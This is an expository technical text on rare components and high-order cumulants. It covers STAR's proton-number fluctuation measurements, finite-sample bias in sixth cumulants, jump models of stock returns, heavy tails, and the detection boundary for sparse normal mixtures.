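Missing some of the protons also makes the rare component harder to see directly. With a perfect detector, about 70 of the 144,393 events would contain fewer than 20 protons, and nearly 60 of those would belong to the rare class. At a detection efficiency of 65%, the means of the two classes fall to 26 and 16.5 protons. The distance between them shrinks from 2.5 to 1.9 standard deviations of the bulk, and the shoulder in the distribution becomes barely visible.

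### Why ordinary cumulants do worse

The ordinary sixth cumulant combines all the factorial cumulants up to order 6:

κ₆ = C₁ + 31C₂ + 90C₃ + 65C₄ + 15C₅ + C₆.

The alternating terms largely cancel in this sum. For the counts before efficiency correction, Bzdak and Koch give about 1,970 for 65C₄, −4,600 for 15C₅ and 3,080 for C₆. With the smaller terms included, κ₆ is only about 180.

κ₆ and the factorial cumulant C₆ use the same events and the same powers of the count, but κ₆ combines them in a way that removes most of the signal without a similar reduction in the error. For a bulk with a standard deviation of 4.9 protons, ordinary scatter alone gives κ₆ a standard error of nearly 1,000 in a sample of this size, more than five times its value. The error on C₆ is 41% of its value.

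If the rare events had more protons than the bulk, all their contributions to κ₆ would be positive and this cancellation would not occur. So the advantage of factorial cumulants here depends partly on the sign of Δ.

### The first phase of measurements

The evidence for a nonzero fourth-order value weakened before the higher orders had been tested. In their final analysis of the first phase, Abdallah and colleagues found that C₄/C₁ in the most central events at 7.7 GeV was only 1.04 standard errors from zero, including systematic uncertainties. The preliminary C₄ had been nearly four times its quoted uncertainty. Both analyses used the same run of about 3 million events of all centralities, so the difference came from the analysis and its treatment of uncertainties.

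Aboona, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *Beam Energy Dependence of Fifth and Sixth-Order Net-proton Number Fluctuations*, then reported the fifth and sixth factorial cumulants at collision energies from 3 to 200 GeV. To reduce the errors, they used the most central 40% of events instead of the top 5%, which gave 1.2 million events at 7.7 GeV. They also refitted the two-component model to their own measurements up to order 4 at each energy and compared its predictions with the data.

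At 7.7 GeV, C₄ was large and positive and C₅ was negative, as the model predicted, but the errors were too large to draw a conclusion. Above that energy, the factorial cumulants were close to zero and showed no significant alternation, except at 54.4 GeV, where the signs changed from order to order at a level of 2.5 to 3 standard errors. The model fitted to the data at that energy did not predict this. The team concluded that the data above 7.7 GeV did not support two components and left the question at 7.7 GeV to the second phase.

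### The second phase

In the second phase, STAR recorded 45 million usable events at 7.7 GeV, 15 times as many as in the first. An upgraded tracking chamber detected more of the particles, which let the team determine centrality more accurately.

The fourth-order results appeared first, in *Precision Measurement of (Net-)proton Number Fluctuations in Au+Au Collisions at RHIC* (2025). The preliminary values behind the fit imply κ₄ = 136 and κ₂ = 38, a ratio of about 3.6. In the new data for the most central events, this ratio was below 1, the Poisson value, at every energy. (The new ratio is for protons minus antiprotons, but this makes little difference at 7.7 GeV, where there is less than one antiproton per hundred protons.) The fit also requires C₄/C₁ = 170/40, or about 4.3, but the axis on STAR's plot of C₄/C₁ is marked only from −0.5 to 0.5.

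A companion analysis, *Precision Measurements of Kinematic Scan for Fluctuations of (Net-)proton Multiplicity Distributions* (2025), describes C₄ as near zero and C₃ as positive. The fit had used C₄ = 170 and C₃ = −10, the two values that had suggested a rare class with fewer protons. Such a class contributes a negative amount to C₃, so the change of sign removes the evidence from C₃.

The same analysis varied the rapidity window, the range of particle directions along the beam included in the count. In a mixture of two classes, ε does not depend on this window, while Δ grows roughly in proportion to its width. C₃ should therefore grow as the cube of the width, and C₃/C₁ as the square. The preliminary data had been consistent with this kind of growth, which Bzdak and colleagues took as support for their model. In the new data, the fitted exponents for C₃/C₁ ranged from 0.8 to 1.7, below the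 predicted 2.

In December 2025, *Measurement of Fifth- and Sixth-Order Fluctuations of (Net-)proton Number in Au+Au Collisions* (published in *Physical Review C* in May 2026) directly tested for a two-component structure and found no evidence of one. It reports that C₄, C₅ and C₆ show no alternation of sign within their uncertainties at any energy from 7.7 to 27 GeV. The central values may increase with order, but only with marginal significance. UrQMD, which simulates particle collisions without a phase transition, shows a similar trend.

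STAR again fitted the two-component model to the new values up to order 4, and this fit did not predict alternating signs either. The agreement between model and data at orders 5 and 6 is therefore not evidence for a second class. Because C₄ is near zero, the model no longer needs a rare component far from the bulk to fit the data.

### How much the new data exclude

The measurement of C₅ and C₆ used the most central 40% of events, whereas the original prediction was for the top 5%. STAR calculates the cumulants in narrow ranges of centrality and then averages them, so if the rare class were confined to the top 5%, the predicted values would shrink by a factor of eight, to about −330 for C₅ and 5,100 for C₆. With 18 million events and an efficiency of 65%, the statistical errors from a Poisson bulk would be roughly 40 and 700. The diluted signal would therefore still be seven or eight times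 the statistical error, and its signs would alternate.

The fourth-order data test the original class of events without this dilution. The top 5% now contains about 2.25 million events, which reduces the expected statistical error on C₄ from 45 to about 11, so a true C₄ of 170 would lie about 15 standard errors from zero. The component that Bzdak and colleagues inferred, with 0.33% of the events and 15 fewer protons, is therefore absent from the new data.

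A smaller component could still be present. At the same offset of −14.7, a share of 0.024% would change C₄ by only one standard error. If the component's events had just 5 fewer protons on average than the bulk, Δ⁴ would be only 625, so the component could make up nearly 2% of all events and still change C₄ by the same amount.

The new data differ slightly from predictions without a critical point. Vovchenko and Koch (2025), in *Proton cumulants from hydrodynamics in light of new STAR data*, found that the measured C₂ was higher and C₃ lower than in a fluid calculation between 7.7 and about 10 GeV. A class of events with fewer protons would raise C₂ and lower C₃, but so could other effects, and without a measurable C₄ the data do not determine how many fewer protons such events would have. A 2026 review, *The phase structure of QCD*, concludes that models without a critical point reproduce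 the most central data reasonably well.

The absence of two components also does not rule out an abrupt phase transition. The matter might pass too far from the transition for the less likely phase to appear in a measurable share of events, or it might not last long enough for droplets of a second phase to form. At 3 GeV, Aboona and colleagues found that the data agreed with UrQMD, which suggests that ordinary particles dominate there. STAR has collided one beam with a fixed gold target to study energies between 3 and 7.7 GeV, where an abrupt transition could still leave two classes of events.

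## One event in a million: sixth cumulants from too few collisions

A high cumulant can depend on a handful of observations even when all the data come from one source, in which case the rare observations are the far tail of the bulk. For example, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Limited Statistics on the Measured Hyper-Order Cumulants of Net-Proton Distributions*, reproduced the negative values of STAR's sixth cumulants in simulations with neither a phase transition nor a second component.

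### Why the sign matters

STAR reports these results as the ratios κ₅/κ₁ and κ₆/κ₂ of the net-proton number (protons minus antiprotons), which cancel most of the dependence on collision size. Lattice QCD, which solves the theory of quarks and gluons numerically on a grid, predicts that both ratios are negative near the gradual transition that occurs when matter only slightly outnumbers antimatter. Models with and without this transition all give positive ratios up to fourth order, so orders 5 and 6 are the first at which the sign could be evidence of the transition.

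In the first phase of the energy scan, Aboona and colleagues found that κ₆/κ₂ became more negative as the energy fell from 200 to 7.7 GeV. They considered this qualitatively consistent with a gradual transition. But no value was more than 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the significance of finding negative values at more than half of the energies was also 1.7 standard errors.

### A million events from one distribution

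The simplest model of a net-proton count is the Skellam distribution, the difference between two independent Poisson counts. With means λ₁ for protons and λ₂ for antiprotons, its cumulant generating function is

K(t) = λ₁(exp(t) − 1) + λ₂(exp(−t) − 1).

Every odd cumulant is λ₁ − λ₂ and every even one is λ₁ + λ₂, so κ₅/κ₁ and κ₆/κ₂ are both exactly 1. Chen and colleagues set λ₁ = 31.217 and λ₂ = 0.963 to match STAR's most central collisions at 11.5 GeV. These values give a mean of 30.3, and a variance and sixth cumulant that are both 32.2. The first phase had about a million such collisions.

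They put the probability of a count of 58 or more at 6.35 × 10⁻⁶, or six to seven events in a million. These events contribute 0.0013% of the mean. But in a sample of a million, one extra event at 60 adds about 30⁶/10⁶ = 729 to the sixth central moment, the leading term of κ₆. The other terms, mainly −15μ₂μ₄, cancel about half of this, so κ₆ rises by about 340, which is more than ten times its true value.

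Chen and colleagues then removed all counts above a chosen limit from the exact distribution and recalculated the ratios. With the limit at 70, both ratios stayed close to 1. As they lowered the limit, both fell and eventually turned negative. For a limit of 60, a direct calculation gives κ₆/κ₂ ≈ −16. Counts above 60 have a combined probability of just under one in a million, but removing them changes κ₆ from 32 to about −520.

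A real analysis can lose such an event through a detector fault or an overly strict selection. To imitate this, the team generated 30 samples of a million events each and deleted one random event with a count above 58 from every sample. The ratio κ₆/κ₂ fell every time. According to the full formula, each deletion should lower it by at least 8, and by about 11 on average.

### Skewed scatter around the right average

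As with a rare component, an unbiased estimate depends on how many tail events the sample happens to contain. A million events from this Skellam distribution contain 0.96 counts above 60 on average:

| Counts above 60 | Share of samples | Average estimate of κ₆/κ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | −16 |
| 1 | 37% | 2 |
| 2 | 18% | 20 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 43 |

The weighted average of the last column is 1, the true value. Variation among the more common counts adds a scatter of about 36 within each row, so estimates from different rows overlap heavily. The overall standard error is about 41, and reducing it to 1 would take about 1.7 billion events.

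*Effect of limited statistics on higher order cumulants measurement* shows this kind of scatter in simulated collisions at 200 GeV, where the true κ₆ is 9.8. One sample of 100,000 events gave −117, and one of 10 million gave −2.2. The estimates fell on both sides of the true value, mostly within one standard error of it. Measuring κ₆ to within 10% would take 588 million events, by the paper's estimate.

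Scatter of this kind cannot explain an average over many samples that is consistently too low. For that, the estimator itself must be biased.

### The bias of the plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate of a cumulant is a derivative of log M̂(t), where M̂(t) is the average of exp(tX) over the N observations in the sample. On average M̂(t) equals M(t). The logarithm curves downwards, however, so an unusually low M̂(t) reduces it by more than an equally high one raises it. For large N, the average of the logarithm is therefore too low by the variance of M̂(t) divided by 2M(t)²:

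E[log M̂(t)] ≈ K(t) − [M(2t)/M(t)² − 1]/(2N).

For positive t, M̂(t) depends heavily on the largest observations. A tail that appears in only some samples increases the variance of M̂(t), and therefore the shortfall.

For a Gaussian, M(2t)/M(t)² = exp(σ²t²). Taking the sixth derivative at t = 0 gives a bias of −60σ⁶/N in κ₆, compared with −6σ⁴/N in κ₄. The same calculation for the Skellam distribution above gives a bias of about −74,000/N in κ₆/κ₂ and −1,900/N in κ₅/κ₁.

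With a million events in one sample, the bias in κ₆/κ₂ is −0.07, which is trivial next to a standard error of 41. With 10,000 events, the bias is −7.4.

### Narrow bins

STAR's analysis does involve samples that small, because each of its centrality bins contains only collisions with the same number of other charged particles. Wider bins would mix collisions in which the nuclei overlap to different degrees, and the differences in their mean proton counts would add to the cumulants. The team weights each bin by its number of events when averaging them.

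Averaging reduces random scatter but leaves a bias that all the bins share. Suppose a million events fall evenly into 100 bins, all with the Skellam distribution above. The estimate of κ₆/κ₂ in each bin has a bias of −7.4, and so does the average of the estimates. Its expected value is −6.4, compared with 0.93 for the undivided sample. Splitting a sample into R bins multiplies the bias by about R.

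Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The sixth order cumulant of net-proton number in Binomial distribution*, simulated single bins of different sizes for collisions at 200 GeV. The true κ₆/κ₂ in their model was about 0.23. The average estimate was below zero for bins of fewer than 100,000 events and agreed with the true value at 500,000. The plug-in formula predicts this well, giving a bias of −0.27 at 100,000 events and −0.05 at 500,000.

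Wider bins help up to a point. In *Measurement of the ratio of the sixth order to the second order*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2016) generated 450 million collisions at 11.5 GeV with UrQMD, the simulation without a phase transition, and divided them into smaller samples. With one bin for each particle number, the average κ₆/κ₂ in central collisions was still too low in samples of 90 million events. With bins covering 1% of centrality each, the average became stable once samples exceeded 10 million events. Bins of 2.5% were too wide because variation in the overlap raised the ratio in less central collisions.

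The same paper shows how misleading the error bars can be. In samples of 5 million events with the narrowest bins, 13% of the estimates lay more than three standard errors from the value for the full data set, when about 0.3% should. (The problem also affects the fourth order: Chen, Li and Wu (2013), in *Influences of statistics and initial size fluctuation on high-order cumulants*, had already found that narrow bins led to underestimates below 19.6 GeV.)

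The 2024 simulations cover the most central 40% of collisions, again with one bin for each particle number. Chen and colleagues averaged 1,000 samples of each size. Although the true κ₆/κ₂ was 1, the average was clearly negative below 20 million events, close to zero at 100 million, and still below 1 at 200 million. The average κ₅/κ₁ was negative only below 3 million events and approached 1 above 50 million.

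Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to the missing tail, and the event counts suggest that the specific cause is the plug-in bias. The sixth-order ratio needed roughly 30 times as many events as the fifth-order one to rise back to zero, and the formula gives a factor of 38 for the most central collisions and less for the others. Using k-statistics in every bin would remove this bias but not reduce the scatter.

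### Weighting by the estimated error

Weighting each estimate by its estimated error can introduce another bias. As at fourth order, the estimate and its estimated error rise together, so high estimates get too little weight.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Several problems on the measured hyperorder cumulants of net-proton distributions*, tested this at sixth order with 50 Skellam samples of 100,000 events each. The error-weighted average of κ₆/κ₂ was lower than the event-weighted average. They found the same problem in simulated data sets of 100 million collisions across all centralities. The 10–20% centrality class alone had more than 100 bins, most with fewer than 100,000 events. Event-weighted values scattered around 1, while error-weighted values were significantly lower.

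Using error weights only at the last step, to combine four centrality classes, causes a different problem. The standard error of κ₆/κ₂ grows as the square of the variance of the count, so a class with twice the variance has four times the error and gets one-sixteenth of the weight. In the simulations, the most central 10% of collisions had almost no influence, and the result for 0–40% was indistinguishable from that for 10–40%. These collisions are the most likely to reach thermal equilibrium and undergo a phase transition.

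Chen and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio in each bin and then averaging the ratios, weighted by number of events. This reduced the error to 60–70% of that from averaging κ₆ and κ₂ separately, about as much as doubling the data would. The average over 30 simulated data sets was near 1. With so few data sets, that average is uncertain by up to about 1, so it does not contradict the bias found in 2024.

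### Negative ratios without a phase transition

In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues also divided 96 million UrQMD collisions at 11.5 GeV into samples of 5 million or 1 million. The average κ₆/κ₂ was negative in both cases and significantly lower for the smaller samples, although the collisions were the same. Skellam simulations with the same average counts gave almost the same values. At these sample sizes, physicists can infer little from the measured ratio about how the protons were produced.

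They then simulated STAR's first-phase measurements at 7.7, 11.5 and 14.5 GeV. The Skellam simulations gave negative values of κ₆/κ₂ that became more negative at lower energies, as in the data, and both ratios agreed with STAR's within the uncertainties. The trend with energy came from the sample sizes, since STAR had recorded fewer collisions at lower energies.

The simulations may understate the effect, because they assumed 3 million events in the most central 40% at 7.7 GeV, but STAR had only 1.2 million.

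STAR had checked the negative value at 7.7 GeV in two ways. The k-statistics agreed with the plug-in estimates within the statistical errors, but those errors are large, and the agreement shows only that the bias is smaller than they are. The team also drew random samples from the 1.2 million events, with replacement, ranging in size from 50,000 to 5 million. The ratio was more negative in the smaller samples and levelled off near the measured value in the larger ones. Aboona and colleagues acknowledge that the available events limit this test. Like the bootstrap, it cannot add tail events missing from the original data, so the ratio had to level off near the measured value whether or not that value was correct.

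Even a genuinely negative κ₆/κ₂ would not establish a phase transition. If protons and antiprotons each follow a binomial distribution with success probability p, the ratio is

κ₆/κ₂ = 1 − 30p(1 − p) + 120p²(1 − p)².

The ratio becomes negative once p exceeds about 0.042, where the variance is only 4.2% below the Poisson value. STAR's measurements at 200 GeV are consistent with p between about 0.01 and 0.06, and Chen and colleagues calculated that the ratio falls from 0.71 to −0.31 over that range.

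### The second phase

Chen and colleagues predicted in 2024 that both ratios would rise notably in the second phase, which recorded 10 to 20 times as many collisions at each energy. In the second-phase results, reported in *Measurement of Fifth- and Sixth-Order Fluctuations of (Net-)proton Number in Au+Au Collisions*, κ₆/κ₂ moved in that direction. Both ratios now scatter around zero, and the significance of finding κ₆/κ₂ negative at more than half of the energies has dropped from 1.7 to 0.2 standard errors. At 19.6 GeV, the uncertainty on κ₆/κ₂ has shrunk by a factor of six. The rise is not firmly established, because the old and new values differ by at most 1.7 standard errors.

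A κ₆/κ₂ near zero is hard to interpret because STAR still averages over narrow bins. At 7.7 GeV, the most central 40% contains about 18 million events. In simulations with a true ratio of 1, the average was still negative at that sample size. At 19.6 GeV, STAR recorded 270 million events across all centralities, with roughly 100 million in the most central 40%. The simulated average at that size was close to zero, like the measurement.

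The bias cannot also explain why the measured κ₅/κ₁ scatters around zero. At 18 million events, it should lower this ratio by only about 0.2, so a true value of 1 would appear as 0.8. Conservation of baryon number is one possible cause. When it is included in a calculation for a gas of ordinary particles, κ₅/κ₁ is negative below 11.5 GeV without any phase transition. Within their uncertainties, the new ratios agree with both lattice QCD and UrQMD.

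## Stock returns with rare jumps: fitting a model by its cumulants

On most days a share price moves by a percent or so, and on a few days important news moves it much further. Since the 1960s, financial economists have modelled returns as a Gaussian bulk with occasional jumps, and some of them tried to measure the jumps from sample cumulants. (A return here is the logarithm of the ratio of one day's price to the previous day's, so that returns add up over time.)

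### Jumps at random times

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, combined continuous price movements with sudden jumps. On a day with m jumps, the return in such a model is

X = Y + J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₘ,

where Y is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The number of jumps follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and the jump sizes are independent draws from one distribution. The sum of the jumps is a compound Poisson variable.

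Let M_J(t) be the moment generating function of a single jump. For m independent jumps it becomes M_J(t)ᵐ, and averaging over the Poisson probabilities gives

Σ exp(−λ)·λᵐ/m!·M_J(t)ᵐ = exp(λ(M_J(t) − 1)).

The logarithm is λ(M_J(t) − 1), whose n-th derivative at t = 0 is λE[Jⁿ]. Therefore

κₙ(X) = κₙ(Y) + λE[Jⁿ],

exactly and at every order, however large λ is.

Ball and Torous (1983), in *A Simplified Jump Process for Common Stock Returns*, allowed at most one jump a day, with probability ε. Their model is a two-component mixture, and the jumps contribute log(1 + ε(M_J(t) − 1)) to the cumulant generating function. The n-th cumulant then gains εE[Jⁿ] only to first order in ε. If every jump has the same size Δ and λ = ε = 0.01, the contributions in units of Δⁿ are:

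| Order n | Compound Poisson | At most one jump a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.0093 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.0071 |
| 8 | 0.01 | −0.0009 |

The models differ mainly because the Poisson version sometimes produces two jumps on the same day. This happens about once in 20,000 days, or 80 years of trading. But a double jump is twice as large, so at order 8 it contributes 256 times as much as a single one. Twenty years of prices would probably contain no such day and could not show which eighth cumulant is right, or even its sign.

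### Solving for the jumps

With Gaussian jumps, the full model has five parameters: the mean and standard deviation of the bulk, the jump rate, and the mean and standard deviation of the jumps. Press (1967), in *A Compound Events Model for Security Prices*, used a four-parameter version and proposed estimating the parameters by cumulant matching, which means setting the sample cumulants equal to the model's formulas for them and solving for the parameters.

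Press applied the method to ten stocks from the Dow Jones Industrial Average, with prices from 1926 to 1960. The fitted distributions often agreed closely with the data, although Press warned that the samples might be much too small for efficient estimates. Close agreement also provides little information about the jumps, since ordinary days determine most of the distribution's shape.

Beckers (1981), in *A Note on Estimating the Parameters of the Diffusion-Jump Model*, modified the method. As Mongwe (2015) explains in *Analysis of Equity and Interest Rate Returns in South Africa*, Beckers set the average jump to zero. The distribution is then symmetric, its third and fifth cumulants vanish, and the equations have to use orders 2, 4 and 6. If s is the standard deviation of the jumps, these are

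κ₂ = σ² + λs²
κ₄ = 3λs⁴
κ₆ = 15λs⁶

and the solution is

s² = κ₆/(5κ₄)
λ = 25κ₄³/(3κ₆²)
σ² = κ₂ − 5κ₄²/(3κ₆).

The true cumulants of such a model always give possible parameter values, but sample cumulants may not. A negative estimate of κ₄ gives a negative jump rate. If the estimate of κ₆ is too small compared with that of κ₄, the last equation subtracts more than the total variance and gives a negative σ², a possibility Beckers had already noted.

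The method works worst for stocks with few or no jumps. In a large Gaussian sample, the estimates of κ₄ and κ₆ are uncorrelated and each is negative about half the time. The solution makes sense only when both are positive, so about three quarters of such samples would give a negative jump rate or a negative variance.

A sample with one enormous return x gives possible but misleading parameter values. If that day outweighs all the others, κ₄ is about x⁴/N and κ₆ about x⁶/N. The size x then cancels from the equation for λ, leaving Nλ = 25/3. Whatever the length of the record, the solution describes about eight jumps with a standard deviation of 0.45x, when the data contain one jump of size x.

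Mongwe compared cumulant matching with other methods on 1,000 simulated years of 252 trading days each, with 0.3 jumps a day. The true annual variance of the bulk was 0.04. In 95% of the simulations, cumulant matching estimated this variance at between −0.061 and 0.071. The range for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed returns most probable, was about 0.031 to 0.050.

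This comparison put cumulant matching at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the simulated jumps averaged +5% and the equations assume an average of zero. Even with unlimited data, the equations would have given a variance of about 0.012. But negative variances also appeared in a second set of simulations, where the average jump was only 0.5%.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is less sensitive to extreme returns because it does not raise them to the sixth power. A return ten standard deviations from the rest is almost certainly a jump, and the method counts it as roughly one. When jumps are this distinct, maximum likelihood nearly amounts to counting them, and no estimate of a rare component's share can do better than that.

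Strictly speaking, though, the likelihood has no maximum. If the bulk's mean equals one of the observed returns and σ shrinks towards zero, the density at that return grows without limit, while the jump component keeps the density at the other returns above zero. Mongwe proves this for Merton's model and discusses a remedy by Honoré, which fixes the ratio of the jumps' standard deviation to σ so that neither can shrink to zero without the other.

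Maximum likelihood can also miss jumps when they are small. In Mongwe's second set of simulations, jumps occurred at a rate of 0.07 a day and had a standard deviation of 3%, compared with about 1.3% for the bulk. A year contained about 18 jumps on average, yet the most common maximum likelihood estimate of the jump rate was zero. Fitting a two-component mixture gave a most common estimate of 0.057, which is closer to the true rate.

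The mixture allows at most one jump a day, so it can only estimate the probability that a day has any jumps. With 0.3 jumps a day, that probability is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 0.259. The mixture gave 0.256, which seemed to be an underestimate when compared with the rate of 0.3.

When the model is fitted to real prices by maximum likelihood, the jumps are surprisingly common. Beinert and Trautmann (1991), in *Jump-diffusion models of German stock returns*, fitted the compound Poisson model to 48 German stocks and the DAX index, using up to 30 years of prices. The model with jumps fitted every stock's daily returns significantly better than a single Gaussian. But the fitted rates ranged from about one jump every nine days to more than one a day. For Siemens, the fitted jumps came every two or three days and had a standard deviation of 1.5%, only about twice that of the bulk.

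Jumps this frequent are hardly rare, and the fits to the DAX suggest that they are not distinct events either. The fit to daily returns gave one jump every 16 days, with a standard deviation of 2.4%. If the model were right, weekly returns over the same 30 years should give five times the daily rate, or 0.31 jumps a week, of the same size. They gave 0.12 jumps a week, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. At each time scale, the second component probably describes whatever returns are too widely spread for one Gaussian.

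A more flexible model can have a good likelihood and still get the high-order cumulants wrong. *A simulation and empirical study of the behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator*, by Bégin and Boudreault, examines models in which volatility (the standard deviation of returns) also changes over time. Across nine indices and more than 6,000 stocks, they found that maximum likelihood could not reproduce key higher moments. They proposed a version that targets those moments directly, but this makes the fit depend more on the few days that dominate them.

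### One day's share of the fourth moment

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, measured how few those days can be. For 43 price series, including stock indices, currencies, commodities and interest rates, the paper sums the fourth powers of all daily returns and gives the share that came from the day with the largest move. In 10,000 Gaussian returns, this share would be about 0.6%.

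The table shows five of the series. The last two columns follow from Taleb's figures if a year has 250 trading days, with the size of the largest move in standard deviations of all the returns:

| Series | Years | Kurtosis | Share from one day | Size of that move | Kurtosis without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 160.3 | 94% | 36 | 12 |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 38.2 | 79% | 25 | 9 |
| Crude oil | 26 | 29.0 | 79% | 20 | 7 |
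| Nikkei | 23 | 52.6 | 72% | 22 | 17 |
| British pound | 38 | 6.9 | 5% | 8 | 7 |

The kurtosis of daily S&P 500 returns is 38 when the sample includes the crash of 19 October 1987. Calculated from the other 14,000 days, it is 9, three times the Gaussian value. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the kurtosis of future returns, because that depends on how often such crashes happen, and the data contain only one.

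### A rare component or a heavy tail

A day like this could come from a rare component, whose readings have a typical size. It could also come from a heavy tail with no typical size, in which the probability of a move larger than x falls off as x^(−α) and moments of order α and above are infinite.

The crash alone can hardly distinguish a rare component from a heavy tail. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common heavy-tailed model with α = 3. If daily returns followed it independently, the chance of at least one move beyond 25 standard deviations in 14,000 days would be about 30%. A rare component centred at that distance, with ε = 1/14,000, has a 63% chance of producing at least one return in the same period. The crash is therefore only about twice as likely under the rare component, even though ε and Δ were chosen to fit it.

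The two models make very different predictions about the next such day. A rare component would produce another move of about 25 standard deviations, and after a few more such moves the estimate of the fourth cumulant would stabilize. Under the heavy-tailed model, moves beyond 25 standard deviations average about 38 standard deviations, and any one could be much larger.

Taleb obtained more extreme days by pooling all 43 series, measuring each move in multiples of the average absolute move. Upward moves of more than 5 averaged 6.5, those above 10 averaged 13.9, and those above 20 averaged 35.9. With a single rare Gaussian component, the average would approach the threshold as the threshold rose beyond the component's typical moves, so the growing gap favours a heavy tail. This evidence is limited because only six moves exceeded 20, and pooling series whose jumps differ in typical size could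 produce a similar pattern.

A finite moment can be impossible to estimate if the sample contains one jump or none. Poisson jumps can present this problem, although Taleb regards them as a mild form of fat tails that is easy to handle because all the moments are finite.

### When the fourth moment is infinite

If α is 4 or less, the fourth moment of the distribution is infinite. The sample fourth moment is always finite, but it does not converge as the data accumulate. With α = 3, it typically grows as the cube root of N, so eight times as many days roughly double it. It rises abruptly with each record move and drifts down in between. Removing the bias with a k-statistic cannot help, because there is no finite fourth cumulant to estimate.

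If a distribution has a finite fourth moment, the largest day's share of the sum of fourth powers shrinks towards zero as N grows. For example, if a rare component dominates the fourth moment, the share is roughly 1/(Nε) once the sample contains many rare readings. But for a tail with α = 3, the share does not shrink, and in a long record the sum is on average only four times its largest term, whatever N is.

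In 14 of Taleb's 43 series, one day supplied at least a quarter of the total, as in the table's first four rows. In 17 others, including copper, wheat and the pound, the largest day supplied 6% or less. With independent returns and α = 3, a share this small would occur in only about one sample in 100. Those series probably have a larger α, or the model of independent returns is wrong for them.

Measuring α directly does not settle whether the fourth moment is finite. Taleb made more than 40,000 estimates of α from different samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1. An estimate of 3.5 could therefore easily come from a distribution with α above 4.

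Kurtosis over longer periods provides a check on the compound Poisson model, which assumes that daily returns are independent. The cumulants of independent returns add, so over T days κ₄ and κ₂ both grow by a factor of T, and the excess kurtosis, κ₄/κ₂², falls by a factor of T. Gold had a daily kurtosis of 11.9, so the model predicts about 3.9 for ten-day returns and 3.1 for 66-day returns. Taleb measured 14.5 and 16.6. The largest day supplied only 4% of the sum of the fourth powers, so no single day explains the high values.

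Changing volatility is a likely explanation. If turbulent months alternate with calm ones, large moves come in clusters, and summing the daily returns within a cluster does not average out those moves. A mixture of calm and turbulent days can then have high kurtosis without any jumps. Bates (2008), in *U.S. Stock Market Crash Risk, 1926–2006*, discusses models in which the pace of random price movements varies over time. Such models are hard to estimate from returns alone because that pace cannot be observed directly, so earlier studies relied on option prices instead.

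## What any test can detect: sparse normal mixtures

Deciding whether a rare component exists at all takes less information than estimating its cumulants. In *Some problems of hypothesis testing leading to infinitely divisible distributions*, Ingster (1998) found how far from a Gaussian bulk the component must lie before any test can reliably detect it. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) found a simple test that reaches this limit.

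### The detection boundary

A statistician has N independent readings and two hypotheses about them. Under the null hypothesis, every reading comes from the bulk, a standard normal distribution that the statistician knows exactly. Under the alternative, a share ε of the readings comes instead from a normal distribution with mean z and variance 1.

If ε and z stayed fixed, a large enough sample would always reveal the rare component. The theory therefore makes the component rarer as the sample grows and lets the offset increase only slowly:

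ε = N^(−β)
z = √(2r log N)

The expected number of rare readings is N^(1−β), which falls as β grows. The offset z is √r times √(2 log N), which is roughly the largest of N bulk readings and equals 5.26 for a million readings.

The difficult cases have β between 1/2 and 1. When β is below 1/2, the sample mean is enough to reveal a component at any fixed offset, because for large N the shift εz is much larger than the standard error of 1/√N. When β is above 1, most large samples contain no rare reading.

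Between these values, the outcome depends on the detection boundary:

r = β − 1/2 for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
r = (1 − √(1 − β))² for 3/4 < β < 1

The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the data are under the two hypotheses. If r lies above the boundary, the test's probabilities of raising a false alarm and of missing a real component both approach zero as N grows. If r lies below it, these two error probabilities add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is little better than tossing a coin.

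For a million readings, the formulas give these values:

| β | Expected rare count | Smallest detectable r | Offset z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 251 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.25 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.47 | 3.59 |

The boundary is a limit for large N, so these offsets are only a rough guide at this sample size.

### Evidence from every order

To look for the rare component at order n, the statistician can average the Hermite polynomial Heₙ over the readings. As with the k-statistic, the bulk gives this average a variance of n!/N and the rare component shifts it by εzⁿ, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

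Nε²z²ⁿ/n!.

Orders 1 and 2 also count as evidence, because the statistician knows the mean and variance of the bulk.

Under the null hypothesis, the averages at different orders are uncorrelated. The best weighted combination of them therefore has a squared signal-to-noise ratio equal to the sum over all orders:

Nε²(z² + z⁴/2! + z⁶/3! + …) = Nε²(exp(z²) − 1).

The factor multiplying N is the chi-square distance between the two distributions. If p₀ is the density of the bulk and p₁ that of the mixture, this distance is the integral of (p₁ − p₀)²/p₀. The connection to Hermite polynomials comes from the ratio of the densities:

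p₁/p₀ − 1 = ε(exp(zx − z²/2) − 1) = ε·Σ Heₙ(x)zⁿ/n!, summed from n = 1.

When we square this and average over the bulk, the products of different orders average to zero, leaving ε²·Σ z²ⁿ/n!. *Solving the Ho--Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves the corresponding decomposition for mixtures whose components also differ in variance, provided the distance is finite.

The chi-square distance limits how well any test can perform, including tests that do not use moments. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) notes that the distance for a sample of N readings is (1 + χ²)^N − 1, where χ² is the distance for one reading. This is at most exp(Nχ²) − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 1 minus half the square root of the sample's distance. If Nχ² approaches zero, this lower bound approaches 1, so no test can do much better than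 guessing.

Suppose that β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, which is exactly on the boundary. The table shows the squared signal-to-noise ratio at two sample sizes:

| Order n | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
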